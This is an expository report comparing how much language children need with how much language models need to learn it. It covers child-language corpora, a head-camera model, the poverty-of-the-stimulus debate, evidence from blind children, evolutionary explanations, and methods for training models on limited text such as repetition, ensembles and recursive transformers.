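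Feng and colleagues measured 175 features of each text to explain the remaining differences. The best predictors of the scores included how strongly each word predicts the next, how varied the sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech are, and how much the child and the caregiver said. With 175 features and only 25 training texts, several of which overlap, some features would match the scores by chance. The amount the child said is also largely a measure of how much text there was.

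They then compared the models with the children's vocabularies, which the parents had recorded on checklists. Children tended to say a word earlier if the models gave it a higher probability, but a simple count of how often the word occurs predicted the age at which children say it at least as well. Because the analysis used the typical age for each word across all the children, it can't show whether a child learned to talk sooner if the language in their home produced a better model.

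### Sixty-one hours from one child's camera

Transcripts leave out everything the child sees. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on words and pictures from one child, Sam, who wore a head-mounted camera at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1% of the time Sam was awake in that period and contained 37,500 utterances, or about 225,000 words. A child in the middle case hears that many words in 18 days.

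The model has two networks. One turns a still image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for an utterance. Training brings the two lists closer together when the image and the utterance come from the same moment, and pushes them apart when they don't. The researchers didn't label which object a word referred to, or build in the assumption that words refer to objects.

In the test, the model had to match a word to one of four pictures, so guessing would score 25%. It was right 61.6% of the time on frames from Sam's own videos, covering 22 things such as "ball", "car" and "stairs". When Vong and colleagues trained it on the same images and utterances in mismatched pairs, the score dropped to 26.7%, so the original model had learned from which words and images occurred together. CLIP, a similar model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7%.

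A harder test used pictures of 64 objects on a white background, as in laboratory studies of infants. Vong and colleagues' model scored 34.7% and chose correctly more than half the time for only 16 of the objects. CLIP scored 99.4%. Sam's family had used the words for these objects from three times ("kayak" and "pizza") to 481 times ("ball").

The model confused "hand" with "sand" because the adults mostly mentioned hands while Sam was playing in sand. Vong and colleagues estimate that the model learned as much from one correctly labeled picture as from at least seven utterances in the recordings.

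Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that today's models don't need as much input as they get "in order to make meaningful generalizations". The study supports him for a few dozen nouns that name visible things, while children understand about 300 words on average at 18 to 24 months. The study doesn't show that a model could learn a language this way. Vong and colleagues tested no verbs or sentences, and they expect verbs and abstract words to be harder to learn from still frames. They also don't address how words relate to beliefs and intentions.

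### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Learning that "ball" means a ball is a different problem from learning grammar, where the old dispute concerns rules that children seem to know without having heard the evidence for them. Yang and colleagues set out Chomsky's argument in steps, which come to this:

1. A child has to find the right rule among many possible ones.
2. What she hears is finite, contains mistakes, and fits several of these rules equally well.
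3. Children nevertheless arrive at the right rule, and do so reliably.
4. A learner with only general-purpose abilities would have no dependable way to pick it out from such evidence.
5. Children must therefore be born with constraints that are specific to language.

Yes/no questions are the standard example. A child who hears only short ones, such as "Can my walrus giggle?" from *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018), could conclude that speakers move either the first auxiliary verb ("can", "will", "is") or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results only in longer sentences like "The girl who is singing is happy", where only the second rule gives the right question.

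Parents don't explain this, and they don't correct mistakes that children never make, so a child's only evidence comes from the rare longer questions.

A 2015 article, *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?*, disputes the claim that the evidence children hear is too thin to learn grammar from. It estimates that they hear 42 million words between the ages of one and five, assuming 3,600 words an hour for eight hours a day. That hourly rate is over three times what day-long recordings show, so the total is probably about double what it should be.

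The objection could still hold with a smaller total. In the middle case, a five-year-old has heard 23 million words, or almost six million utterances if they are as short as those in CHILDES. If only one utterance in ten thousand distinguished the two rules, she would have heard nearly 600 that did. She might also learn the rule from related sentences that don't distinguish the two directly, such as statements with relative clauses.

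Whether a few hundred examples and a lot of indirect evidence are enough depends on the learner. If a neural network, which has no built-in grammar, learned the right rule from the amount of language a child hears, the fourth step of the argument would fail.

### Four rules and a hundred million words

Yang and colleagues built POSH-BENCH to test this. The earlier results for yes/no questions and "wanna" come from it, and it covers two other rules that linguists have long used in the argument. One limits what words like "herself" can refer to. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the word has to refer to the girl, so "The boy said the girl likes himself" is wrong even though the sentence mentions a boy. The other is that a question word can't be moved out of certain parts of a sentence, called islands. English speakers accept "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he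 trust Jack after seeing?"

The benchmark has 4,500 sentence pairs, all made from common words. Yang and colleagues also made filtered versions of the 10-, 30- and 50-million-word training sets, removing every sentence that directly shows the right rule for questions, "herself" and "wanna". The table gives scores for networks of GPT-2's design trained on these filtered sets and on 100 million words of unfiltered text. The next column gives scores for a much simpler program that only counts how often sequences of up to five words occur. The last column gives children's accuracy in earlier experiments, which used different tasks.

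| Rule | Network, 10 million words | Network, 50 million words | Network, 100 million words | Five-word counts, 100 million words | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68% | 72% | 82% | 64% | 78% to 93%, depending on the type, at about 4 |
| "Herself" and "himself" | 53% | 65% | 73% | 43% | 89% at 6 |
| Yes/no questions | 56% | 54% | 52% | 58% | 80% at about 5 |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 85% | 92% | 74% | like adults by just under 4 |

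On islands and "herself", the networks did better than chance and improved with more text. Yang and colleagues take this as a challenge to the view that children cannot learn such rules without inborn grammar. Children still learned them from much less language than the networks did. A child of six and a quarter has heard about 29 million words in the middle case and gets "herself" right 89% of the time, while the network reached 73% after more than three times as many words.

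After 10 million words, the networks scored 56% on yes/no questions. This is statistically better than guessing, but it is poor evidence that they had begun to learn the structural rule, because the word-counting program did slightly better at all four sizes and cannot represent the structure of a sentence. The program also scored 74% on "wanna", so much of that test may depend on which words commonly occur together. "Herself" is a better test, because the program scored below chance on it.

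The networks averaged one to three points higher when trained on the filtered text, which lacked the direct evidence, than when trained on text of the same size that included it. Either the networks learned what they knew from indirect evidence, or the direct examples, which made up at most 0.2% of sentences, were too rare for them to use. The second explanation seems more likely for the questions, because the networks learned almost nothing about them either way.

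Yang and colleagues also trained networks on Wikipedia, and write that the child-scale text led to better results than Wikipedia on questions, "herself" and "wanna". Their scores support this for "wanna", and for "herself" at 100 million words (73% compared with 61%). On yes/no questions, however, the networks trained on Wikipedia scored four to nine points higher at every size.

In a last experiment, the researchers tested three plausible built-in constraints, applied before or during training on 10 million words. They trained one network first on strings of nested brackets, to prepare it for structures inside structures. They guided another with a diagram of each sentence's grammar, and made a third depend mostly on the nearest words early on, to imitate a young child's short memory. The diagrams helped most on general tests of grammar such as BLiMP. On POSH-BENCH the gains were small and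 scattered. Diagrams helped with questions and "herself", while brackets combined with the short memory helped with islands. None of these constraints made a network learn as well as a child, though other constraints, or other ways of building these in, might do better.

### What a model can show about a child

Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, explain when such results carry over to people. Researchers who suspect that children need some advantage, such as an inborn rule or a certain kind of sentence, can train a model without it. If the model learns anyway, and has no other advantage over a child, then children could probably learn without it too. If the model fails, the reason may be the missing advantage or anything else that the child has and the model lacks.

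A model's failure is conclusive only if the model has every advantage a child has. Nobody can build such a model at present, since children see, touch, hear tone of voice and talk with other people. It is easier to take advantages away from a model, for example by giving it less text. Warstadt and Bowman therefore expect successes to be more informative than failures, and think models are better suited to refuting claims about inborn grammar than to supporting them.

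By this reasoning, the networks' failure on yes/no questions doesn't show that children are born with the rule, because the networks had no pictures and nobody to talk to. Yang and colleagues point out that blind children learn language normally, so the lack of pictures is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But blind children do have conversation, so this argument doesn't rule out the lack of conversation as a cause.

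The successes are also hard to interpret, because these models learned under different conditions from a child. A network trained on text gets punctuation and spaces between words, neither of which a child hears. Even the smaller corpora in POSH-BENCH were about a quarter written text, and the networks could go through them more than once. Vong and colleagues acknowledge similar advantages for their model, which learned from transcribed words and saw the same frames many times. It also benefited from Sam's choices about where to look. But it had only 1% of Sam's experience and couldn't act on anything it saw.

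In a June 2025 talk, *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, Jeffrey Bowers objected that networks and children learn under conditions too different for such results to count against inborn knowledge of language. He was referring to both the head-camera model and the small models that learn grammar. His objection is strong where a model has help that a child lacks, but weaker where a model succeeds with less to work with than a child has.

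If a model learned a grammatical rule from data that perfectly matched a child's, that would show that children don't need to be born knowing the rule. Warstadt and Bowman note that children might be born knowing it anyway. A child who is born knowing part of the grammar has a head start over one who has to work it out, so evolution could have favoured inborn knowledge of rules that can also be learned.

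## Explanations for why children need less language

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a child needs less language than a model, but they have measured only one, sight, well enough to estimate its effect. Sight explains little of the difference, since a blind toddler needs perhaps one and a half times as much language as a sighted one to reach the same vocabulary. The other proposed reasons are evolution, conversation, the child's own development and a better way of learning. They overlap, and nobody knows how much each contributes.

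The gap these explanations must account for depends on the task, and on the grammar tests it ranges from almost nothing to a factor of more than 160.

Frank adds that some of the difference may come from the tests. Developers test their models on hard reasoning problems, while psychologists give children simple tasks and help them. Most experiments with children also involve more than words, so a text-only model can't take them in the same form. He still expects a difference to remain, because adults pass most of the models' tests despite having heard and read far less.

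### Evolution as earlier training

Children may need less language because evolution did part of the learning in advance. A count of the words a child hears starts at birth, but her brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection. Frank describes two versions of this claim. In one, infants already know something about objects, events and beings that act on purpose. In the other, their brains are structured to acquire such knowledge quickly. Both versions predict abilities that appear after little or no experience.

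The neuroscientist Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces to other things the first time they see one. They still have to learn to recognise individual faces, and Zador thinks inborn circuits often work like this, as a framework that experience fills in. He suggests that the language areas of the human brain may be such a framework for words and syntax, but his evidence concerns animals and perception and doesn't show this for language.

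Zador describes evolution and learning as two nested loops. The outer loop changes the genome over generations, and the inner loop changes one brain over one lifetime. Training a network from random numbers has to do the work of both. If the lives of a child's ancestors count as data, the child has far more training data than the network. But each life adds very little information to the genome, because selection depends only on how many offspring an animal leaves.

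### What fits in a genome

The usual objection is that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge. Zador compares its capacity with the information needed to specify the wiring of the human brain, which has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Picking one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a complete list of 10¹⁴ connections takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has 3 × 10⁹ letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is about 600,000 times less. *Lost in translation* counts only one bit per connection, and the total is still about 17,000 times what the genome can hold.

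The genome therefore has to contain rules for growing the brain's wiring rather than a complete wiring diagram. A short rule can specify a great many connections. Zador's simplest example is a grid in which every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. He calls the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may even help, because only general rules can get through it. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial neural networks to study how a simple genome can produce a complicated circuit that works with minimal learning.

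The genome is far too small to hold a wiring diagram of the brain, but it has ample room for constraints on grammar. This doesn't show that it contains any. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess was 12.5 million bits for everything a person knows about English, or 0.2% of the genome's capacity, and 697 bits for grammar. A little inborn information can also replace a lot of data. For example, choosing between the two rules for yes/no questions takes one bit, but the networks that Yang and colleagues trained on 100 million words still hadn't learned the right one.

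Vocabulary makes up nearly all of the 12.5 million bits, and none of it can be inborn, because a baby can learn any language. Evolution could give children concepts to attach words to, but they still have to hear the words.

A stronger objection is that language is recent. According to Zador, the basic plan of the neocortex, the part of the brain that seems to produce much of human intelligence, is about 100 million years old, while modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago. Evolution has therefore had little time to build elaborate machinery for grammar. Zador concludes that language may be fairly easy to add to a brain that already does what a mouse's brain does. Languages may also have adapted to children, since a construction that children can't learn doesn't survive into the next generation. In that case, children could guess grammar well without any gene having evolved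 for the purpose.

### Pretraining as a stand-in for evolution

Some AI researchers accept that evolution gives children a head start and see pretraining as the model's equivalent. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. His example of a built-in ability was that a zebra can run after its mother a few minutes after birth, too soon to have learned how. Developers can't rerun evolution, he said, but training a model to imitate internet documents also gives it a lot of knowledge and ability, which they can build on with further training.

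Patel objected that evolution supplies a procedure for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. He put human DNA at three gigabytes, although at two bits a letter it is about 0.75 gigabytes. The parameters of Llama 3 70B take up roughly 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds the circuits that let it solve problems and learn from a prompt, but that only the circuits are really needed. He would like to remove most of the facts and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

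In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that the difference in sample efficiency is a genuine puzzle but probably doesn't matter in practice. Models start as random numbers, whereas a newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs. He therefore places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning. He places learning within a prompt, which he says trained models do very well, between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

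If this is right, the fair comparison is between a child and a model that has finished pretraining, and the model does much better. Like a four-year-old, it can use a new word after one example. But a four-year-old still remembers the word a week later, and Karpathy complains that you can't tell a model something and have it remember.

The analogy between pretraining and evolution also leaves out an advantage the model has. Evolution did not involve text, whereas the model trains on what people wrote after they had acquired language, including most of what they have learned since. Nor does the analogy reduce the number of tokens a developer needs, since it only compares them with evolution instead of with the language one person hears and reads.

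### What blind children show about sight

Children usually see what people are talking about, which a model trained on text never does. If that were the main reason children need so little language, blind children should have great difficulty learning to talk, or need to hear far more words than sighted children.

Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024), in *The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, tested this with the largest sample so far, 40 children who had been blind from birth and had no other diagnosis. Most earlier studies had fewer than ten children, because congenital blindness is rare and often comes with other conditions. The 40 children were 7 to 57 months old, with an average age of 24 months. Parents ticked the words their child said on the same kind of checklist that Frank used, and the researchers worked out the age at which the typical sighted child says that many.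 For example, a blind child of 30 months who says 300 words matches a typical sighted child of 25 months and counts as five months behind.

The blind children were 7.2 months behind on average, so the average blind child had the vocabulary of a sighted child of about 17 months. At the middle rate of 4.6 million words a year, the blind child had heard about 9.2 million words and the sighted child about 6.4 million, a ratio of 1.4.

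That ratio is rough. About a fifth of the blind children were ahead of the typical sighted child, while others were years behind, and nobody has validated the checklist for blind children. The delay also grew with age in this sample, so the ratio for a four-year-old could be larger. But even a ratio several times as large would explain almost none of a data gap of five orders of magnitude.

Campbell and colleagues also found no reliable difference between the blind and sighted children's words in length, part of speech, or how concrete their meanings were. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children*, a review, reports no significant difficulties with syntax, even in complex sentences. Blind children do have trouble with pronouns, which they start to use productively only at around four, often saying "you" for "I" and the reverse. Blind adults are fluent and recognise words faster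 than sighted adults on some tests.

Blind children don't seem to need much more or richer speech than sighted children to become fluent. *Comparing language input in homes of young blind and sighted children* (Campbell, Righter and colleagues, 2025) analyzed day-long recordings of 15 blind children and 15 sighted children of similar age and background. The two groups heard similar amounts of adult speech, similar shares of it were addressed to the child, and the sentences were about equally long and varied. The blind children heard slightly more talk about the past, the future and things that might happen. With 15 children in each group, the study could have missed a small difference.

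Sight does help children learn words. *A Role for Visual Memory in Vocabulary Development*, a review of research on sighted children, reports that children aged four to six learn and remember new words better when they see pictures of what the words mean. It also links visual skills such as sustained attention to larger vocabularies in infancy. The blind children's delay fits these findings.

This evidence covers only sight, but grounding also includes touch and movement. A blind toddler holds the cup while her mother says "cup", and she feels the water when someone says "bath". No comparable study covers children who also lack touch or movement, so acting on the world could give a larger advantage than the ratio of 1.4 suggests. The advantage could also be much larger for common sense than for vocabulary, since a vocabulary checklist doesn't measure whether a child knows that cups break.

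### Conversation, pointing and feedback

Part of the blind children's delay may have social causes. Sighted infants follow other people's gaze and begin to point at around 10 to 12 months, which lets parents name what the child is interested in. Blind infants can't follow a gaze, point less often, and reach for a sounding object only at 8 to 12 months. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a 2026 review, reports that they are also less likely to start an interaction and slower to develop joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and know that they do. A blind child may therefore miss some chances to hear an object's name while interested in it, as well as the sight of the object. If so, the ratio of 1.4 already includes some of the effect of social interaction.

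Frank argues that conversation helps children learn because they take part in it and adults simplify some of what they say to them. A text corpus offers neither advantage. If he is right, children should learn more from a word when they have prompted it. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson cite supporting experiments in which 18-month-olds learned a label better if an adult said it after the child had pointed.

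Campbell, Righter and colleagues cite several studies of natural variation between families in which children who exchange more turns with their parents later have better language skills. A child who already talks well probably also gets more replies, so the causes may run both ways. The Tseltal infants are harder to explain on this view because they learn words even though adults rarely address them.

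Researchers also disagree about how closely parents adjust their speech. Frank writes in his 2026 preprint that parents do not typically fine-tune it to the child's level. Campbell, Righter and colleagues cite work showing that parents speak more slowly to young children and repeat words more often to infants than to older children. Both claims can be true if parents simplify their speech for toddlers in general but don't track exactly what their own toddler knows.

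In principle, a learner who chooses what to ask can need far less data. Finding a number between 1 and 1,000 takes at most ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions, but about 500 guesses on average if you try the numbers in turn. A child can't ask enough questions to learn everything this way. Zador points out that one system for answering questions about images trained on more than ten million question-answer pairs. A child asking one question every second for 14 hours a day would need about 200 days to ask that many.

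A toddler might more realistically get 100 useful answers a day, or about 180,000 by the age of five. That is plenty for learning several thousand words, since it allows dozens of answers for each. It helps much less with grammar, because the answer to "What's that?" is usually a noun. Five-year-olds rarely ask about relative clauses, and nobody has estimated how much conversation helps children learn them.

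Frank's other piece of evidence is ChatGPT, which he thinks probably responds so well in conversation because it was trained on people's ratings. But the model already knows English when that training teaches it how to answer people, so the example is weak evidence about how a child learns English.

### Rowland and colleagues' framework

In June 2025, six researchers combined several of these explanations in *Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues; journal version dated 2026). They call their account a constructivist framework, meaning that children build their language system step by step from what they hear. The framework has four components, which seem to correspond to four of the paper's keywords: a language-ready brain, a multimodal environment, active learning and dynamic development.

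The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, where Caroline Rowland works, puts the argument more strongly in its announcement *Brains over Bots* (2025). The announcement attributes children's advantage to how they learn rather than how much information they receive. Children crawl towards toys, put them in their mouths and point at them, and their ways of learning change as they grow. But the announcement also stresses that children get cues from several senses at once, which is extra information, so the two claims don't fit together well.

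The announcement's best-known figure is that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years, but it doesn't give the calculation. In 92,000 years at the middle rate for a child, a person would encounter about 420 billion words, or 550 billion tokens, which is close to the size of the corpus OpenAI prepared for GPT-3.

The framework predicts that a child who lacks one source of help will learn more slowly but will still learn, and evidence from blind children supports this. It is harder to test how much each component contributes, because an account in which everything helps can fit almost any result unless its supporters estimate the size of each contribution. Rowland and colleagues present the framework as a basis for future theories, so those estimates may come later.

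### A learner that changes

Frank thinks changes in children's brains as they grow might explain why their word learning speeds up with age while models' does not. He suggests that older children get more from each sentence because their memory is better and they process speech faster. He also suggests that they use the language they know to learn more of it. For example, a child who knows all the words in "The rabbit is eating a dax" except "dax" can guess that a dax is food, while a baby who knows none of the words gets almost nothing from the sentence.

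These changes could be very large if Frank's fitted formula is taken literally. It implies that a word heard at 36 months counts 3^(κ−1) times as much as one heard at 12 months, where κ is the fitted exponent. The lowest exponent in his main analysis, 10.6, gives a factor of about 38,000, and the lowest from the method he also used for models, 6.3, gives about 340. A factor of 38,000 would by itself cover most of the data gap, but it is doubtful because a three-year-old's memory is very unlikely to be thousands of times better than a one-year-old's. The exponent also partly measures when children become able to pronounce words. Any part of the effect that reflects better learning could still be substantial.

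Researchers could separate the two causes by studying children who are adopted abroad at four or five and start learning a new language. They have an older child's memory but know none of the language's words. If maturing memory and speed matter most, they should need to hear far fewer words than toddlers from the first day, whereas if known words matter most, they should start slowly and then accelerate as toddlers do. The test isn't perfect, because these children have already learned what words are for from their first language.

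Sorting a model's training text from easy to hard has mostly failed to produce the same effect, and a model has no equivalent of a maturing brain. Frank notes that models may learn new words quickly if developers train them to do so on many small learning tasks, a method called meta-learning.

Maturation is hard to separate from evolution, since the genome largely controls the schedule of brain growth. Karpathy believes that much of what looks like learning in animals is maturation.

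### A better way of learning

One learner has a better learning algorithm than another if it reaches the same level with less data when both start from the same point and receive the same kind of input. Researchers can easily test this with two networks but not with a child and a network, because they can't start a child from random parameters or raise one on text alone.

The best-known advocate of the view that people may simply learn better than models is Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now head of Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he accepted that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, which would help explain how a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. But he argued that language, mathematics and programming are too new for evolution to explain why people learn them reliably. He concluded that people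 "might have just better machine learning, period".

Zador draws almost the opposite conclusion from similar facts. He thinks animals do well so early because of innate structure rather than an undiscovered learning algorithm. He also cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no learner can do well on every possible problem. A learner that needs little data must already favour some answers over others. If so, people can't be better than machines at learning everything. They have biases that suit the problems they face, and the origin of those biases needs explaining.

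Sutskever's recency argument is also incomplete. People invented mathematics and programming languages, and they kept the versions that people could learn. A student who takes up programming at 18 has already heard and read about 160 million words and spent a dozen years at school. Her few months of practice build on that earlier learning, much as a model's response to a prompt draws on its training.

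Evolution and a better learning algorithm can be parts of the same explanation for why children need less language. If evolution passed on a general procedure for learning, as Patel suggested, that procedure would be the better algorithm, and evolution would be its source.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining wastes data. Patel calculated that Llama 3 70B stores about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each of the 15 trillion tokens it trained on. A model of this kind holds about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in a prompt, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared the parameters to a hazy memory of something read a year ago. The ratio exaggerates the difference because the 320 kilobytes are storage space, not knowledge, but it fits the observation that models learn quickly from a prompt and slowly from pretraining.

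"A better algorithm" is partly a label for whatever the other explanations don't account for. Suppose a model needs 160 times as much text as a person to match adults on a grammar test. Dividing by 1.4 for sight, and by 4 on the generous assumption that every word a child hears comes with a clear lesson, leaves a factor of about 29. That remainder would include the effects of a better algorithm, any inborn grammar, maturation and unknown causes, as well as errors in the other estimates. The division also assumes that the causes work independently, although a child who points at a dog and hears its name is using sight and conversation at once.

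### What a developer could copy

Developers can't repeat evolution, but they could copy a result of it that is simple enough to write down. Zador's example is convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same detectors at every position. A network that learns to recognise a cat on the left of a picture therefore recognises one on the right without further examples. The design was partly inspired by the brain's visual system. The small size of the genome is encouraging, because whatever a child inherits has to fit in less than a gigabyte, but it is difficult to find out what that is. The three constraints on grammar that Yang and colleagues built into networks brought only small gains.

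Developers already use pretraining as a substitute for evolution, and it works. This approach does not help a developer who is short of text, because pretraining is the step that uses the text.

Developers can easily imitate sight in a crude way with images, video or robots, but evidence from blind children suggests that this would save little text in learning a language. Conversation is harder to imitate because human teachers are expensive, and a larger model used as the teacher has already been trained on trillions of tokens. It would be cheaper to let a model choose its next training text based on what it predicts badly, much as the BabyLM entry AMLM did.

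A network could also be given more memory and speed during training, much as a growing brain gains them. This may not help, because a child's limits at 12 months could be only a handicap that she outgrows. It would help if a model's existing knowledge let it learn more from each new page than from the one before, but Frank's results suggest that ordinary pretraining doesn't produce such a model.

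The most useful explanation for developers would be that children learn with a better algorithm, since software is easy to copy. Sutskever told Patel that he had ideas about such an algorithm but couldn't discuss them freely. He also said that a human neuron may do more computing than people think, which could be an obstacle. A network that learned like a child might then need far more computation per word than present models use. A developer with plenty of chips and no more text would probably accept that.

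## How much more a model can learn from a fixed amount of text

Engineers can measure how far computation makes up for missing text by fixing the amount of text, using as much computation as they can, and seeing how much the model improves. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, report the largest gain so far. Their models trained on 100 million tokens of web text, about 77 million words, and predicted new text as well as a standard model would after 1.3 billion tokens. That 13-fold gain is just over one order of magnitude, while the data gap between a 13-year-old and a model trained on ten trillion tokens is about five orders of magnitude.

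Researchers call this factor data efficiency. If an ordinary training recipe needs D′ tokens to match the performance a better one reaches with D tokens, the better recipe has a data efficiency of D′/D. The figure depends heavily on the ordinary recipe, since almost any recipe looks efficient compared with a badly tuned one.

### What another pass is worth

The simplest way to use more computation is to train on the same text again. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, some for up to 1,500 passes over their data, to measure how quickly repetition becomes less useful. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion tokens.

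To describe the decline, they replaced the amount of text in the scaling law with effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would have been worth as much:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of tokens in the corpus, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. The table applies the formula to a corpus of 100 million tokens.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Value of the last pass compared with fresh text |
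|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 100 million | 100% |
| 4 | 400 million | 372 million | 85% |
| 10 | 1 billion | 777 million | 57% |
| 16 | 1.6 billion | 1.05 billion | 38% |
| 46 | 4.6 billion | 1.53 billion | 5% |
| No limit | No limit | 1.6 billion | 0% |

By this formula, repetition can never be worth more than 16 times the original text. It also takes much more computation. With 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss from 20 to 60 passes and a model 20 to 60 times larger than the best size for a single pass, which took about 7,000 times as much computation.

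### Where the 2023 formula fails

In the formula, an extra pass over the text can be useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that repeats its text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which engineers call overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs, such as those with 44 passes, and noted that the formula doesn't cover it.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that the formula's predictions become more optimistic as the number of repeats grows. It proposes a formula in which the model keeps learning from repeated tokens while the harm from overfitting increases, and this harm grows faster for larger models and smaller corpora. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) also finds that corpus size matters, based on training runs of 100 passes over corpora of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. A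 single value of R* therefore can't be right for every corpus. A human-scale corpus is small for a training corpus, so the table above probably overstates how much repetition would help.

### Larger models and ensembles

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for ways to prevent overfitting when training on 200 million tokens of web text. Under a standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this with weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training and makes memorising harder. Their largest models needed more than 30 times the usual amount. With weight decay tuned for each model size, loss kept falling as the models grew, and the largest one matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 2.1 times as much text.

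Kim and colleagues gained more by training an ensemble, which is a group of models that start from different random numbers and whose predictions are averaged. One theory of why this helps, even though every model trains on the same text, is that text contains several clues to the same prediction and each model happens to learn only some of them. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each had a data efficiency of 3.75. They estimate that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would reach 5.17.

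These gains are in addition to those from repetition, since the standard recipe also repeated its text and they had tuned the number of passes. They found similar gains for corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens. Their forecast that the gains persist for larger corpora is based on curves fitted to four corpus sizes.

Kim and colleagues also report a data efficiency of 17.5 on mathematical text. They started from Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had already pretrained, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models beat a single model trained on the full 73 billion. This is less impressive than it seems, because the single model used its original developers' settings, which were poor. Smaller batches alone raised the average score after training on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5, more than a third of the way to the ensemble's 40.6.

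### A contest on 100 million tokens

Researchers can compare such methods directly in an open contest, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Entrants all train on the same 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, with no limit on time or computation, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. In March 2026, Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much text. The ensemble had 180 parameters per token, whereas the usual rule is 20 tokens per parameter.

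Mandal and colleagues, most of whom work at Q Labs, wanted more ensemble members without training each one from scratch. Their method, q0, works in cycles of two passes through the text:

1. At the start of a cycle, the program raises the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. This pushes the model away from the solution it had settled on.
2. The program then lowers the rate until the model settles again, and saves a copy.
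3. In later cycles, the model also learns to match the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible next token. These carry more information than the one token that actually came next.
4. After training, the program gives each copy a weight according to how much it helps the group predict a small text that none of them has trained on.

Two runs of 128 passes each produced 128 copies, which together had a data efficiency of about 12, compared with 10 for eight separately trained models that used the same number of passes. Extending the total from 256 passes to 960 raised the efficiency only to 12.9, so this approach may be close to its limit. In those 960 passes the models processed 96 billion tokens, more than 100 times as many words as an ordinary 60-year-old has heard and read.

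Mandal and colleagues estimate the gain at 16 when they measure it by accuracy on science and common-sense questions. This figure is uncertain because the longest run averaged 66.0% and the eight separate models 64.4%, while the error on each of the three tests is 1 to 1.3 points.

### Recursive transformers

More passes and more parameters both help a model memorise. In August 2026, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, tried to add computation without adding either. An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, has a stack of layers with separate parameters. A recursive transformer has one layer and uses it repeatedly:

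1. It looks up a list of numbers for each token in the passage.
2. It runs these lists through the layer, which combines each token's list with those of the tokens before it.
3. It feeds the results back into the same layer, 16 or 24 times in all. Only a few small scaling factors and offsets differ from one round to the next.
4. It converts the final lists into probabilities for the next token.

The researchers also shrank the model's vocabulary tables, which take up most of a very small model. A table with 640 numbers for each of 32,768 tokens has 21 million parameters, and the model needs one table for input and one for output. Storing 192 numbers per token instead, and expanding them to 640 with a small shared matrix, cuts each table to 6.4 million parameters.

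The models were trained on 10 million and 100 million words, with ten passes through each, which are the BabyLM limits. The score in the table is the average of the scores on BLiMP, COMPS and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. For comparison, the standard models were also trained with extra passes, so that they used about as much computation as the recursive ones.

| Text | Model | Parameters | Computation, relative to the standard model | Average score |
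|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | Best standard model | 29 million | 1 | 45.07 |
| 10 million words | Same, 146 passes | 29 million | 15 | 41.47 |
| 10 million words | Recursive, 16 rounds | 28 million | 15 | 45.80 |
| 100 million words | Best standard model | 1.22 billion | 1 | 63.47 |
| 100 million words | Same, 50 passes | 1.22 billion | 5 | 56.68 |
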